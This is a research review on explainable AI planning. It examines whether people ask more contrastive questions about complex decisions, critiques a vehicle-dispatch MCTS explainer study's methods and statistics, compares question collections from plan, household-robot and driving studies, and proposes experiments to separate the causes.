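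How far it falls should depend on the foil. Anyone who can see the red van can ask about it, but they have to work out a better order for four pickups before they can propose it. Overload would therefore discourage questions about sequences well before questions about single vans. Expertise matters too, and Weld suggests that an ethicist checking a system for fairness might come up with more complex foils than a data scientist.

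A printed list of questions removes this obstacle because the researchers have already named the foils. An overwhelmed participant can tick "Why wasn't the passenger assigned to the vehicle on the upper left?" without first thinking of that vehicle. A study that uses a list could therefore find a shift towards contrastive questions that would disappear if the same people had to write their own.

### People may expect a complicated answer

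Lim and Oppenheimer (2020), in *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching*, propose that people want an explanation to be about as complex as the event it explains. If so, a contrastive answer that names one difference between two vans might seem too simple for a hard decision, and people might want the full explanation instead.

In their first study, 286 people read about events such as a university having a great year, with either one or three details about its success. They rated, on a scale from 1 to 9, how complex a satisfying explanation would be. The average was 5.59 for events with three details and 4.95 for events with one. The researchers found a similar gap when every event had two details: the average was 5.67 when the details mixed good news with bad and 5.15 when they didn't. In another study, 523 people rated explanations that earlier participants had written. Each extra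 point of complexity raised satisfaction by 0.52 points for events with three details, but only 0.24 points for events with one.

This is fairly good evidence that people match the complexity of an explanation to that of the event, but weak evidence against a shift towards contrast. When 201 people wrote their own explanations, they used about 31 words for the events with three details and 26 for the simpler ones. The number of causes hardly differed, at 1.29 and 1.26. People mostly said more about the same one or two causes, and a contrastive answer can also do that. For example, it could name punctuality as the difference between the blue and red vans, then describe the stops that would delay the red one.

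None of the four studies recorded what people asked, and the complex events had more details or details that were more mixed, not more alternatives. The cause of complexity matching is also unclear. It might come from a trade-off that Johnson, Valenti and Keil describe in *Simplicity and complexity preferences in causal explanation*. Simple explanations are usually more probable to begin with, but complex ones often account better for the facts. Lim and Oppenheimer tried to test such a trade-off but could not interpret their results.

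### Familiarity could produce the same shift

People may also ask more contrastive questions simply because they know a system better. Krarup and colleagues base this idea on the drilling project, in which users moved from global to local questions. They say global questions usually begin with "how" or "what", while local ones begin with "why" and are typically contrastive. They went on to test a narrower hypothesis, that people ask more "why" questions than "how" or "what" questions when they know the planner's model well.

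The drilling account is weak evidence. It comes from a 2018 talk by Long, one of the paper's co-authors, and includes no counts of questions. The users' task also changed along with their knowledge, and people checking a model have reason to ask general questions however well they know the system. The share of global questions could fall simply because each may need only one good answer, while every new plan contains new actions to ask about.

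Still, the direction is plausible. Krarup and colleagues mention a study by Haynes, Cohen and Ritter in which people operating an unfamiliar simulation tool mostly asked for definitions. Someone who doesn't know what a "composite score" is will probably ask that before asking why the red van got a low one.

Familiarity is hard to separate from complexity because the two often rise together. A transit agency is likely to give its hardest cases to its most experienced dispatchers. In the dispatch experiment, the number of vans grew in the last two of five scenarios, after participants had gained some practice. An and colleagues suggest that a learning curve may explain why participants rated the team's explanations above the two simpler displays by a growing margin from the first scenario to the last. Practice could also have affected which questions participants chose. They may have been more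 surprised too, since in the fifth scenario the planner chose a more distant van over a nearer one.

### If every "why" question is already a contrast

Miller argues that "why" questions are always contrastive. If he is right, a rise in contrastive questions could just mean that people name the alternative they have in mind more often. Suppose 100 questions about easy decisions include 50 factual questions, 30 that ask "Why the blue van?" and 20 that name another van. For hard decisions, the numbers are 50, 10 and 40. A researcher who counts only explicit contrasts will see the contrastive share double from 20% to 40%, while one who accepts Miller's claim will count 50% both times.

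People might name foils more often in hard scenarios because the listener has more rejected options to guess between. "Why the blue van?" leaves two possible foils when there are three vans and four when there are five, so a random guess would be right half the time with three vans but only a quarter of the time with five. People may also learn to name the foil if a system keeps guessing wrong. Besch and Gerstenberg also gave their 15 stories to four language models. Llama-3.1-70B picked the most popular human choice in 12 stories and GPT-5.2 in 10, but two smaller models did so in only 6 and 5. Random guessing among the three options would get about 5.

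It is harder to tell whether the claim is true. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) contains a weaker version, that people typically understand a "why" question relative to alternatives that depend on the context and the asker's interests. This allows for exceptions, such as the plain-fact questions that Van Bouwel and Weber attribute to curiosity rather than surprise. Besch and Gerstenberg's experiment can't show which view is right, because participants had to choose among contrastive readings and could not answer that the asker had no alternative in mind.

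One defense of the strong claim is that any "why" question can be rephrased as a contrast. *Explanation's Many Contrasts* points out that this works even for "Why did Adam eat the apple?" A dispatcher's "Why the blue van?" would become "Why the blue van rather than not the blue van?" But according to Lipton, whose argument Miller repeats, answering "Why P rather than not P?" means giving all the causes of P, so the rephrased question needs the same long answer as the original. For the claim to mean more than this, the asker must have had a particular alternative in mind, and researchers would need evidence of that. Right after each open "why" question, they could ask people what they had expected instead, and allow "nothing in particular" as an answer.

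The rule for counting a question as contrastive makes a large difference to the results. Krarup and colleagues classified 89.9% of the 168 questions they collected as local and contrastive. When a participant didn't state a foil, meaning the alternative being contrasted with what happened, the researchers assumed it was the opposite of what happened. They therefore read a question about why the plan included an action as asking why the action was used "rather than not being used". Only 35 questions, or 21%, named a different action that the participant had expected instead. A study of complexity therefore needs to report open "why" questions separately from those that name a foil.

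### Testing the explanations separately

An experiment could separate these causes by varying complexity, practice and surprise independently, which gives eight conditions. Participants would see three vans or five, before or after practice on thirty other decisions, and the planner would either choose the nearest van or pass it over. Participants would write their own questions, because a list of questions would supply the foils. The table shows the expected change in the contrastive share when one factor increases and the other two stay the same.

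| Explanation | More complexity | More practice | More surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| More foils | Rises, unless factual questions multiply too | No change | No change |
| Longer full answers | Rises, but only by replacing open "why" questions | No change | No change |
| Surprise | No change | No change | Rises |
| Overload | Falls, especially for contrasts between sequences | Rises as people learn the problem | Rises less among overwhelmed people |
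| Complexity matching | No clear prediction about questions, but people expect more complex answers | No prediction | No prediction |
| Familiarity | No change | Rises | No change |
| Stating the foil more often | Named foils rise, but the total of "why" questions does not | Named foils rise if the system has guessed wrong before | No clear prediction |

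## Choosing from a fixed list: the vehicle dispatch experiment

The claim that people turn to contrastive questions in harder scenarios comes from a single user study, which An and colleagues presented in 2024 at ECAI, a European conference on AI. They ran it mainly to find out whether people liked their explainer, the program that answers questions about the dispatch planner's decisions. The finding about questions takes up one paragraph and one bar chart in the appendix. Because the study was designed for another purpose, several other things changed along with the complexity of the scenarios.

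### How the explainer answers a question

The user fills in the blanks in a question template, and the explainer stores the entries as a few values, such as "passenger 1, drop off, late".

It then turns the values into a formula in computation tree logic (CTL), a formal language for statements about futures that branch. A CTL operator has two letters. The opening letter is A for all branches or E for at least one branch. The letter after it is G if the statement has to hold in every state along a branch, F if it has to hold eventually, and X if it has to hold in the next state. AG in front of a statement therefore means that the statement is true in every state of every future that starts from the present one. For a late drop-off, the formula is

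AG( t_est ≤ t_d + t_allowed )

where t_est is the estimated drop-off time, t_d is the time the passenger asked for, and t_allowed is the delay that the rules permit. The G matters because the estimate can change. A van may be on course to arrive at 5:35, then take on two more passengers and slip to 5:55.

Next, the program tests the inequality at each node of the search tree. In the sample answer about lateness, the passenger wanted to arrive at 5:33 p.m. and the planner had simulated about 150 futures. If the rules allow a ten-minute delay, the limit is 5:43. The passenger arrives by then in about 135 of the futures. In the other 15 or so, which make up the 10% in the answer, she arrives between 5:52 and 6:00, or 19 to 27 minutes late. AG requires the inequality to hold at every node, so these late arrivals make the formula false, and a single one would be enough.

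The choice of operator makes a large difference in this example:

| Formula | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AG(on time) | On time in every state of every future | False |
| EG(on time) | On time throughout at least one future | True |
| EF(late) | Late at some point in at least one future | True |
| AG(late) | Late in every state of every future | False |

An and colleagues use AG(on time) when they describe their method, but their introduction translates the question about a late drop-off as AG(late). With that version, the answer would be "no" unless the passenger was late in every simulated future, and the dispatcher would not learn about the 10%.

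The program also records how badly each failing node breaks the rule, because "true" or "false" alone is not much use to a dispatcher. It uses these records to calculate the percentage of failures and the average, smallest and largest delay. It then puts the numbers into a second template to produce the sentences the dispatcher reads.

The 10% only approximates the probability of a late arrival, because the tree includes futures in which the planner tried poor assignments for later passengers, such as a long detour for the blue van that it would never choose in practice. Some of the 15 late arrivals may come from those futures.

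For a contrastive question, the program runs the same kind of check on the van the user named, including AG(occupancy ≤ capacity), which fails if the van is ever overfull. For a question with tree expansion, it checks the tree from the additional search and also tests whether the plan is sensible. One such test, AF(dropped off), is true if the passenger eventually reaches her destination in every future.

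### The participants and their task

An and colleagues recruited 82 people through mass emails and messages on their institute's Slack, a workplace chat service. Each participant read an introduction to paratransit and then went through five dispatch scenarios, one after the other. In each scenario, a map showed the vans and the waiting passenger, with an arrow from the van that the planner had chosen. The participant then looked at three explanations of the decision:

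- a map that marked any broken rules, much like the screens dispatchers use now;
- a diagram of the search tree with its states, actions and scores;
- the explainer's text, which participants called up by choosing questions from a list.

Participants rated their agreement with four statements about each explanation, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree): they understood it, it was satisfying, it seemed complete, and it helped them assess how reliable the planner was. The explainer's text had the highest average on all four statements in all five scenarios, and its lead was larger among people who knew nothing about MCTS.

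The comparison somewhat favored the text. The page with the list of questions also had the map at the top, so participants were comparing a map with a map plus answers. The text was also the only explanation that let them choose what to see. Still, the text beat the tree diagram even among people who knew MCTS, who should have found the diagram easiest to read.

Participants' knowledge was close to the reverse of a dispatcher's. An and colleagues describe dispatchers as people who know paratransit well and generally lack expertise in MCTS, but about 73% of participants had no particular knowledge of paratransit and about 60% had at least a basic knowledge of MCTS. Participants were asked to imagine that they were dispatchers, but this could not give them a dispatcher's knowledge of the drivers, the streets or the regular passengers.

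It is also unclear how many people answered each part. The percentages for background knowledge fit 67 people (27 of 67 is 40.3%, for example) and the percentages for gender fit 65, but neither set fits 82. Some participants probably skipped questions or dropped out. If some dropped out, the later, more complex scenarios had fewer participants than the early ones, and those who remained were perhaps more interested.

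### What "selecting" a question meant

In the sample page from the survey, the list has seven questions with a box beside each:

| Type | Questions on the list |
|---|---|
| Factual | Will the drop-off be too early? Will it be too late? A third question about the pickup time |
| Contrastive | Why not the van on the upper left? Why not the van on the lower right? |
| Tree expansion | Can you say more about the van on the upper left? Can you say more about the van on the lower right? |

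Participants saw the answer to a question when they ticked its box. They could tick as many boxes as they liked and were asked to avoid unticking any, so they could select a contrastive question without giving up a factual one. A participant who ticked all seven boxes out of curiosity, or to get the survey over with, "selected" every kind of question.

An and colleagues plot the selection rates for each scenario in the bar chart. In scenarios 1 to 3, which they call simpler, participants mostly chose factual questions. In the more complex scenarios, which had more vans and needed more intricate sequences of decisions, they report "a significant increase in the selection of contrastive explanations". They conclude that people find contrastive explanations more beneficial as complexity grows. In their paragraph on these results, they give no percentages and do not say how the selection of tree-expansion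 questions changed.

When people may tick any number of boxes, a "selection rate" could mean the percentage of all ticks that went to one type of question, or the percentage of participants who ticked at least one question of that type. Both depend on how many questions of each type are on the list.

Suppose every participant has a 40% chance of ticking any given box, whatever its type and however hard the scenario. With three factual boxes, the chance of ticking at least one is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. With two contrastive boxes, it is 1 − 0.6², or 64%. If a harder scenario has five vans, and the list has one contrastive question for each of the four rejected vans, the chance of ticking at least one contrastive question rises to 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87%. That is higher than the 78% for factual questions, even though participants' interest in each question has not changed.

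The percentage of ticks behaves similarly. If everyone ticks every question, contrastive questions get 2 of every 7 ticks (29%) on a list of three factual, two contrastive and two tree-expansion questions. They get 4 of every 11 (36%) on a list with three, four and four.

This is only a possible explanation, because the sample page shows the list for just one scenario, and the lists for scenarios 4 and 5 may not have grown. The rates for tree-expansion questions could help test it. A longer list of vans would add tree-expansion boxes as fast as contrastive ones, so both rates should rise together. If only the contrastive rate rose, the length of the list can't fully explain the increase.

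### Whether the increase is significant

In statistics, a "significant" increase is one that would rarely happen by chance if nothing had really changed. An and colleagues report no statistical test of this increase or any other result, so by "significant" they can only mean that the increase looked large to them.

Because the same people went through all the scenarios, the researchers could have run a simple test that counts only those whose answers changed. For example, 30 participants might have ticked a contrastive question in scenario 5 but not in scenario 1, and 12 might have done the opposite. If the scenarios made no difference, those 42 people should split about evenly. A split at least this uneven would happen only about 1% of the time, which most researchers would accept as significant.

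Even then, the test would only show that these people ticked more contrastive boxes in scenario 5 than in scenario 1. To draw conclusions about complex scenarios in general, the researchers would need many of them, and the study had two complex scenarios and three simpler ones. If the five scenarios were ranked by how often people chose contrastive questions, the two complex ones would take the top two places by chance one time in ten, because there are ten ways to pick two scenarios out of five. Reducing that probability would require more scenarios, and recruiting 8,000 participants instead of 82 would not change it.

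### The ratings do not follow the selections

Participants also rated, from 1 to 5, whether the answers to each type of question had enough detail, contained irrelevant details, and conveyed how accurate the planner was. If people found contrastive answers more useful as scenarios got harder, the scores for those answers should rise relative to the others. The scores for sufficient detail do not follow that pattern. The scenario names below come from the conference proceedings version by An and colleagues.

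| Scenario | Factual | Contrastive | Tree expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Delayed arrivals | 4.39 | 4.43 | 4.29 |
| 2. Early arrivals | 4.29 | 4.40 | 4.15 |
| 3. Alternative plan violations | 4.07 | 4.54 | 3.95 |
| 4. Additional vehicles | 4.28 | 4.14 | 4.11 |
| 5. Prioritizing distant vehicles | 4.13 | 4.35 | 4.39 |
| Plain average of the five | 4.23 | 4.37 | 4.18 |
| "All scenarios" in the paper | 4.33 | 4.28 | 4.35 |

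Contrastive answers score highest in the three simpler scenarios, where people mostly picked factual questions. In the two complex scenarios, factual answers score highest in scenario 4 and tree expansion scores highest in scenario 5. On average, contrastive answers score 0.21 points higher than factual answers in scenarios 1 to 3, but only 0.04 points higher in scenarios 4 and 5.

Most of these gaps are too small to mean much. In scenario 5, the scores for contrastive and tree-expansion answers have standard deviations of about 0.6. With 82 raters, each average has a standard error of about 0.07, so a gap of 0.04 could easily be chance. In scenario 3, however, contrastive answers score 0.47 points higher than factual ones, roughly three times the standard error of the difference. That scenario, one of the simpler ones, was about alternatives that break the rules. The clearest advantage for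 contrastive answers therefore seems to come from the scenario's subject, since they can include the broken rule, which factual answers about arrival times can't.

The last two rows of the table are inconsistent. An and colleagues write that participants found contrastive answers the most detailed across all five scenarios, which fits the plain averages, but their own "all scenarios" column puts contrastive answers last. This is more likely an error in the column than a result of having different numbers of raters in each scenario. Tree-expansion answers scored above 4.35 only in scenario 5 and no higher than 4.29 in the others, so about 60% of all their ratings would have to come from scenario 5 to produce the overall average of 4.35.

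The same problem affects the scores for conveying the planner's accuracy. Tree expansion ranks first in the paper's column, at 4.08 against 3.98 for contrastive answers, and according to the text, participants preferred it for this purpose. The plain averages reverse the order, with 4.00 for tree expansion and 4.05 for contrastive answers. The result for irrelevant details is more reliable. Factual answers had the lowest score for irrelevance in every scenario, though often by a small margin.

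None of the three rated statements was about whether an answer was useful, so people may still have found contrastive answers more helpful in hard cases. But the ratings make the selection result less convincing evidence of that. People may tick "Why not the van on the upper left?" because they want to know, then find the answer no better than the others.

The ratings also depend on how the researchers wrote the templates. The sample contrastive answer, headed by the question of why this van is better, lists improvements of "more than 400%" in trips served and "more than 450%" in punctuality for the recommended van. The sample factual answer gives a delay and a percentage. A participant who rates the contrastive answer as more detailed may be responding to those two large numbers, and a different writer could have put equally detailed numbers into the factual answer.

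### What else changed between the scenarios

Complexity rose in the last two scenarios, and so did nearly everything else that might affect people's choices.

Practice is the most obvious example. By scenario 4, participants had seen the same kinds of factual question three times, so they knew roughly what the answers looked like and may have stopped opening them. The factual questions were also at the top of the sample list, where a newcomer would begin. Suppose someone ticks two factual boxes, one contrastive box and one tree-expansion box in an early scenario, which gives contrastive questions 25% of the ticks. If she later gets bored and ticks only one factual box, the contrastive share rises to 33%, even though she still ticks one contrastive box.

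An and colleagues apply their idea of a learning curve only to the ratings of the three explanations, although it fits the choice of questions just as well.

The subjects of the scenarios changed too. Scenarios 1 and 2 were about vans arriving late and early, which the factual templates ask about. A participant who ticks "Will the drop-off be too late?" in a case about lateness is choosing the question that fits. In scenario 5, the planner passed over the nearer van 1 and sent van 3. The natural question there is "Why not van 1?", and it would be just as natural with only two vans on the map. One participant wrote of that scenario, "it clearly explains that vehicle 3 should be taken over vehicle 1". Scenario 3 is some evidence against this explanation, because it was about rejected alternatives, yet An and colleagues report that participants still mostly chose factual questions.

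Scenario 4 tests complexity better than scenario 5 because its main new feature was the additional vans. A rise in contrastive questions from scenario 3 to scenario 4 would be harder to attribute to surprise than a rise in scenario 5, though practice or a longer list could still explain it.

The participants' background could affect the result in either direction. A working dispatcher usually has a van in mind before seeing the planner's choice, and might ask "Why not the red one?" even in an easy case. The contrastive share would then start high and have less room to rise. But a dispatcher can also read a crowded map much faster than a student, and might be the only person in the study able to name a sensible alternative when five vans are on the road.

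The survey ended with a question about whether participants would have liked to ask more questions, and which ones. The answers could show what the list had left out. They could still be worth publishing, since the comments that An and colleagues quote are about the quality of the explanations.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

Researchers could adapt the eight-condition experiment described earlier, which varies complexity, practice and surprise independently, to a fixed list. A few changes would deal with the other problems:

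- Each condition would have at least ten different scenarios, so that the result does not depend on one map.
- The list would always have two questions of each type, in random order, however many vans there are. It would also include the open question "Why this van?", which the original list lacked.
- Participants would choose a single question before they could open any others, so that picking one type means passing over another.
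- Half of the participants would be working dispatchers.

Because the list includes a fixed number of contrastive questions, the experimenters must choose which rejected vans to ask about in the five-van scenarios. A reasonable rule would be to ask about the nearest rejected van and another chosen at random. Always asking about the two most tempting rejected vans would make contrastive questions look more attractive in those scenarios.

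Researchers could analyze the first choices with a multinomial logit model, a standard way of relating choices among several options to the circumstances in which people make them. The probability that a person picks a question of type k is

P(k) = n_k · exp(U_k) / Σ_m n_m · exp(U_m)

where n_k is the number of questions of that type on the list, and the sum in the denominator runs over all the types. U_k is the attraction of one question of type k, which the model builds up from the conditions:

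U_k = a_k + b_k·V + c_k·L + d_k·N + person + scenario

V is 1 if there are five vans and 0 if there are three. L is 1 late in the session and 0 early on. N is 1 if the planner passed over the nearest van and 0 if it didn't. The "person" and "scenario" terms account for people who always like a certain type of question and maps that tend to prompt one. Factual questions are the baseline, with U fixed at 0, so b for contrastive questions measures how much more attractive they become, relative to factual ones, when there are five vans instead of three.

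If all seven questions on the original list (three factual, two contrastive and two tree-expansion) are equally attractive at first, contrastive questions get 2/7 of the choices, or 29%. If b for contrastive questions is 0.7, each of them becomes about twice as attractive in the five-van scenarios, because exp(0.7) is about 2. The ratio of choices among the three types is then 3 : 4 : 2, and the contrastive share rises to 44%. If b is instead 0 but the list grows to three factual, four contrastive and four tree-expansion questions, the share rises from 29% to 36%. A bar chart would show an increase in both cases, but the value of b in the model distinguishes greater interest in contrastive questions from a change in the list.

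One weakness of the model is its assumption that a removed option's share goes to the remaining options in proportion to their popularity. If people chose factual questions 50% of the time and tree-expansion and contrastive questions 25% each, the model would predict 67% factual and 33% contrastive once the tree-expansion questions were removed. But "Tell me more about the red van" and "Why not the red van?" are close substitutes, so most people who would have asked the first would probably ask the second instead, and the result would be nearer to 50% each. A nested logit model allows for this by treating the choice as two steps, in which people first decide whether to ask about an alternative and then how to word the question. It would also show whether harder scenarios make people ask about alternatives more often or only change the wording they pick.

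To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the contrastive share from 30% to 40%, researchers would need about 350 choices from three-van scenarios and 350 from five-van scenarios, if the choices are independent. Ninety people who each make one choice in all eight conditions would provide 720. Researchers could use the same choices to measure the effects of practice and surprise. They would actually need somewhat more, because choices about the same map tend to be alike, and testing whether complexity affects dispatchers more than other people would take several times as many.

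If the original explanation is right, b for contrastive questions will be clearly above zero even when the nearest van gets the trip and the scenario comes early in the session. If practice produced the shift, b will be close to zero and c will be positive. b and c could both be positive, in which case the model would estimate how much each contributed to the shift.

### Follow-ups in 2025 and 2026

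No one appears to have published a replication of the selection result by early December 2026. Later work on explaining MCTS has mostly moved away from fixed lists and has concentrated on whether the answers are correct.

The same group tested its next system, described in *Combining LLMs with Logic-Based Framework to Explain MCTS*, only on questions it had prepared. Lu and colleagues, one of whom also co-wrote the dispatch study, did the same and left user studies for later. Researchers who write their own test questions can choose any mix, so neither test is evidence of what people ask.

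*LogiEx* includes user studies, in which people who work with cyber-physical systems (physical systems controlled by computers) preferred its explanations to the other forms offered. This is evidence about which answers people like, rather than which questions they ask. But because users can type any question into the system, a record of what they typed about easy and hard decisions would test the 2024 claim more directly than another study where people choose from a fixed list.

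*Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty* (Ho, Adang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar tool for scientists who plan a rover's route on the Moon with MCTS. It handles something close to a contrastive question by replanning with the scientist's preferred order of sites, so that the two routes can be compared. The researchers tested it on questions inspired by a science team's needs, including plan comparisons, feasibility questions and simple lookups, and found 90.9% of its answers faithful to the planner's output.

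Ho and colleagues also instructed the assistant to avoid technical terms such as "future rollouts" and "value estimates", because scientists don't think in those terms. This probably makes most answers easier to read, but it makes search questions hard to answer. A scientist who asks how thoroughly the planner examined a rejected route would need an answer about simulated futures, however it is worded.

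The closest thing to independent support comes from the user study in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026), where people supervised a system that steers a vessel away from collisions and saw contrastive explanations of its maneuvers. One participant paid little attention to the explanations in the first scenario because the planned path was clear enough. Another thought contrastive explanations could be useful in complex scenarios with several ships and could shorten reaction times. Both comments fit the idea that contrast matters more in hard cases, but they are two people's opinions about explanations they hadn't asked for.

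## Questions people write in their own words

Without a fixed list like the one in the dispatch experiment, people have to think of the alternatives (foils) themselves. In two studies, fairly similar shares of the "why" questions named an alternative, but the overall figures differ widely. Krarup and colleagues classified 89.9% of the questions they collected about plans as contrastive. In a larger collection about household robots, only about 3% of the questions were "why" questions that stated an alternative. The figures differ because the studies counted the other "why" questions differently and because people asked "why" at different rates.

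### What participants saw and wrote

Krarup and colleagues recruited 15 people through Prolific, a website that finds participants for studies. They were 21 to 39 years old and did not work in planning. Each watched three short animations of plans and received a detailed description of each problem. In the first, a family of five crosses a river, with restrictions on sailing the boat. In the second, trucks and airplanes deliver six packages, and in the third, a robot places objects on a grid.

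Once participants were familiar with an animation, they watched it again and wrote down questions until they had no new ones. They also noted the moment that prompted each question and, if they had one, their reason for asking. For the river crossing they could ask anything, but for the other two animations the researchers wanted only questions about decisions or actions in the plan. The average participant wrote 11 questions in 44 minutes.

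In *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) collected the robot questions from 100 people, also through Prolific. Each person watched four or five short videos of real robots doing housework, such as folding a T-shirt or putting groceries in a fridge. They also read two reports of what a robot had done while its owner was out, with lines like "In the kitchen, I cleaned the dishes." The researchers first asked for questions about what participants had seen that would require the robot to explain itself, then invited questions that went beyond the video. They removed 144 entries, mostly commands such as "Could you clean the fridge?", and kept 1,893 questions.

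In Molaei, Robert and Banovic's *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* (2025), 17 participants each watched six 30-second clips filmed through a windshield: two uneventful drives, two near-crashes and two crashes. The researchers told them that the car was driving itself, although the clips came from a study of ordinary drivers. After each clip, participants could type as many questions to the car as they liked, or none. A researcher posing as the car typed the answers, using experts' notes on the clip. Participants asked over 300 questions in all.

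### How the plan study reached 90%

Of the 168 questions about plans, 157 used "why", 6 used "what" and 5 used "how". The coders then split each "why" question into a fact (what the participant asked about) and a foil (what the participant expected instead). For example, one participant asked why the son had swapped places with the fisherman, and added that the fisherman should have picked up the daughter. When a participant named no alternative, the coders used the opposite of the fact as the foil.

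Krarup and colleagues sorted the questions into eight categories, FQ1 to FQ8 (FQ stands for "formal question"). The wording here is slightly shortened.

| Category | Question | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FQ1 | Why is action A not in the plan? | 17 | 10.1% |
| FQ2 | Why is action A in the plan? | 75 | 44.6% |
| FQ3 | Why A at this point, rather than B? | 35 | 20.8% |
| FQ4 | Why is A outside a certain period, rather than only within it? | 6 | 3.6% |
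| FQ5 | Why is A not before (or after) B? | 10 | 6.0% |
| FQ6 | Why is A not within a certain period? | 2 | 1.2% |
| FQ7 | Why is A at this time, rather than earlier or later? | 6 | 3.6% |
| FQ8 | Not contrastive, or not about the plan | 17 | 10.1% |

The 89.9% figure covers FQ1 to FQ7. FQ8 contains the 11 "what" and "how" questions, plus six "why" questions about other things, such as why a pink square in one animation turned green. Krarup and colleagues consider those six contrastive too, so by their own rule the share is 157 out of 168, or 93%. Because that rule counts every "why" question as contrastive, the result shows how often people asked "why" but is weak evidence of how often they had an alternative in mind.

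Their statistical test has a similar limit. It compares the 157, 6 and 5 questions with an equal split of 56 each, and finds a difference far too large to be chance. But there was little reason to expect an equal split, and the test assumes the questions are independent, although they came from only 15 people. It supports only the conclusion that these people, watching these animations, mostly asked "why".

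The figures are much lower if we count only the questions that name an alternative. FQ3 alone accounts for 21%. It seems fair to add FQ1, because "Why doesn't the plan use the second truck?" names something the planner could have done, just as "Why not the green van?" does. This brings the total to 52 questions, or 31%. FQ5 and FQ6 also concern something that did not happen, and adding them raises the total to 64 questions, or 38%. The wording of FQ4 and FQ7 is ambiguous, so the upper limit is 76 questions, or 45%.

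The other 75 questions, in FQ2, are about why the plan includes some action. A few participants may have added "rather than not doing it", since the coding rule puts such questions in the same category, but they still did not say what the planner should have done instead.

### The same count for household robots

Wachowiak and colleagues started without any categories and built them up from the questions. They ended with 12 main categories and 70 subcategories.

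| What the question is about | Share |
|---|---|
| Details of what the robot did | 21.4% |
| What the robot is able to do | 12.6% |
| How well the task went | 10.7% |
| Why the robot did something | 9.8% |
| The state of the surroundings | 8.1% |
| Times and durations | 6.5% |
| How the robot knew something | 6.4% |
| The robot's beliefs, feelings or opinions | 6.2% |
| Potential issues, such as dropping something | 6.1% |
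| How the robot decided something | 5.4% |
| What the robot will do next, or what needs doing | 4.3% |
| Technical details | 2.7% |

The category counts add up to 1,948, which is 55 more than the number of questions, so some questions probably have two labels. One person did the coding, and a second person coded a sample of 96 questions and agreed on 79% of them. That is good agreement for 12 categories, but every row could still contain small errors.

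There are 190 "why" questions. In 33 of them, the participant mentions another course of action, such as asking the owner before throwing away the milk, and in another 21, an extra task that the robot did not do. Together these make up 28% of the "why" questions and 3% of all questions.

The 33 correspond closely to FQ3 in the plan study, and the 21 to FQ1, so a direct comparison is possible.

| | Krarup and colleagues | Wachowiak and colleagues |
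|---|---|---|
| All questions | 168 | 1,893 |
| "Why" questions | 157 (93%) | 190 (10%) |
| "Why" questions that name an alternative | 52 | 54 |
| As a share of "why" questions | 33% | 28% |
| As a share of all questions | 31% | 3% |

In both studies, around three in ten "why" questions name an alternative, and the gap between 33% and 28% could easily be chance. If only questions that name an alternative count as contrastive, rather than every "why" question, the contrastive share in the plan study falls from 90% to 31%. In the robot study, the share is only 10% even if every "why" question counts. Explaining the rest of the disagreement requires knowing why people asked "why" nine times as often about the plans.

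### Why the plans prompted so many "why" questions

The instruction to ask only about decisions may have encouraged "why" questions, but it did not apply to the river crossing, where 65 of the 67 questions were of that kind. The instruction to note the moment that prompted each question applied to all three animations and may have mattered more. Someone who pauses at a particular moment is looking at an action and will naturally ask why it happened, whereas a question like "What other chores can you do?" isn't tied to any moment.

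The second prompt in the robot study had the opposite effect, since it directed people's attention away from what they had just seen. But it can't explain the whole difference. Even if half of the 1,893 questions came from that prompt and none of those were "why" questions, the "why" share among the others would still be only 20%. The first prompt should also have encouraged "why" questions, because it was about the robot explaining itself.

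More likely, the two groups had different things left to find out. People who have read a detailed description of a river puzzle and watched its solution several times have few facts left to ask about. But they may still wonder why someone who has just crossed has to come back, as these puzzles often require, because the return trip looks like wasted effort until the reason becomes clear. People don't need to ask why a household robot puts dirty dishes in the sink, but a future owner may well want to know how long it takes and whether the robot can also do the laundry.

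The animations may also have affected which "why" questions people asked. Krarup and colleagues credit them to Planimation, a tool that shows the steps of a plan in sequence (Chen, Ding and colleagues, *Planimation*, 2020). Viewers see the actions that the planner chose but none that it rejected, which could be why 75 questions were about an action in the plan and only 17 about a missing one. On a dispatch map, the rejected vans stay in view, so people who wrote their own questions about dispatch might name more alternatives than people who watched these animations.

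Krarup and colleagues take the high "why" share as support for their hypothesis about familiarity with the planner's model, meaning the rules and possible actions of the problem. The result is consistent with that hypothesis but doesn't test it, because all 15 participants had read the same descriptions and there was no less familiar group to compare them with. The participants had also seen a river puzzle only a few times, so they had much less experience with their problem than the drilling engineers whose changing questions suggested the hypothesis.

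### Contrasts that do not begin with "why"

Molaei and colleagues grouped the questions about driving by what the passenger was trying to achieve.

| Purpose | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring trust after an incident | 23.9% | "Did you record their license number?" |
| Learning what the car can do and how it works | 23.3% | "How often can you detect road signs?" |
| Checking a theory about the car's behavior | 18.5% | "Did the rain affect your braking ability?" |
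| Contesting a decision | 18.5% | "Why did you advance when there was a car in front of us?" |
| Learning about the car's status and surroundings | 15.5% | "What is the speed limit?" |

Questions that contest a decision come closest to contrastive ones. In the example, the passenger implies the alternative of staying put without stating it. But the group also includes requests such as "Can you slow down?", which Wachowiak and colleagues would probably have removed as commands. The 18.5% figure therefore measures disagreement with the car rather than the number of contrastive questions. Molaei and colleagues don't say how many of those there were, only that explicit "why not" and "what if" questions were much less common than "why", "what" and "how" questions.

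In one conversation after a near-crash, the participant asked four questions before contrasting the car's action with an alternative. The first was why the car had gone into the center lane, and the answer was that it was avoiding the vehicle behind. The participant then asked whether that vehicle had been too close, whether it had hit the car, and why the car had expected it to. The fifth question was whether the car could have pulled into the right lane instead. It could not, because another car was coming up in that lane. The last question was whether the car had been going too slowly.

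The question about the right lane includes both the fact and the foil, but it is a yes-or-no question. If only "why" questions with a stated alternative counted as contrastive, none of the six would qualify. If any question with a stated alternative counted, one would (17%). Under the plan study's rule, both "why" questions would be contrastive (33%).

The participant also raised the foil late in the conversation. At first they could see only that the car had changed lanes, and the answers gave them a reason to think about other ways of avoiding the vehicle behind. Participants in this study asked three or four follow-up questions for every main question. Nobody answered the questions about plans and household robots, so those collections contain few follow-up questions. If people often think of a foil only after an answer or two, both collections understate how often people would ask contrastive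 questions when using a real system. A single conversation is weak evidence for that, but future studies could easily check it by recording each question's position.

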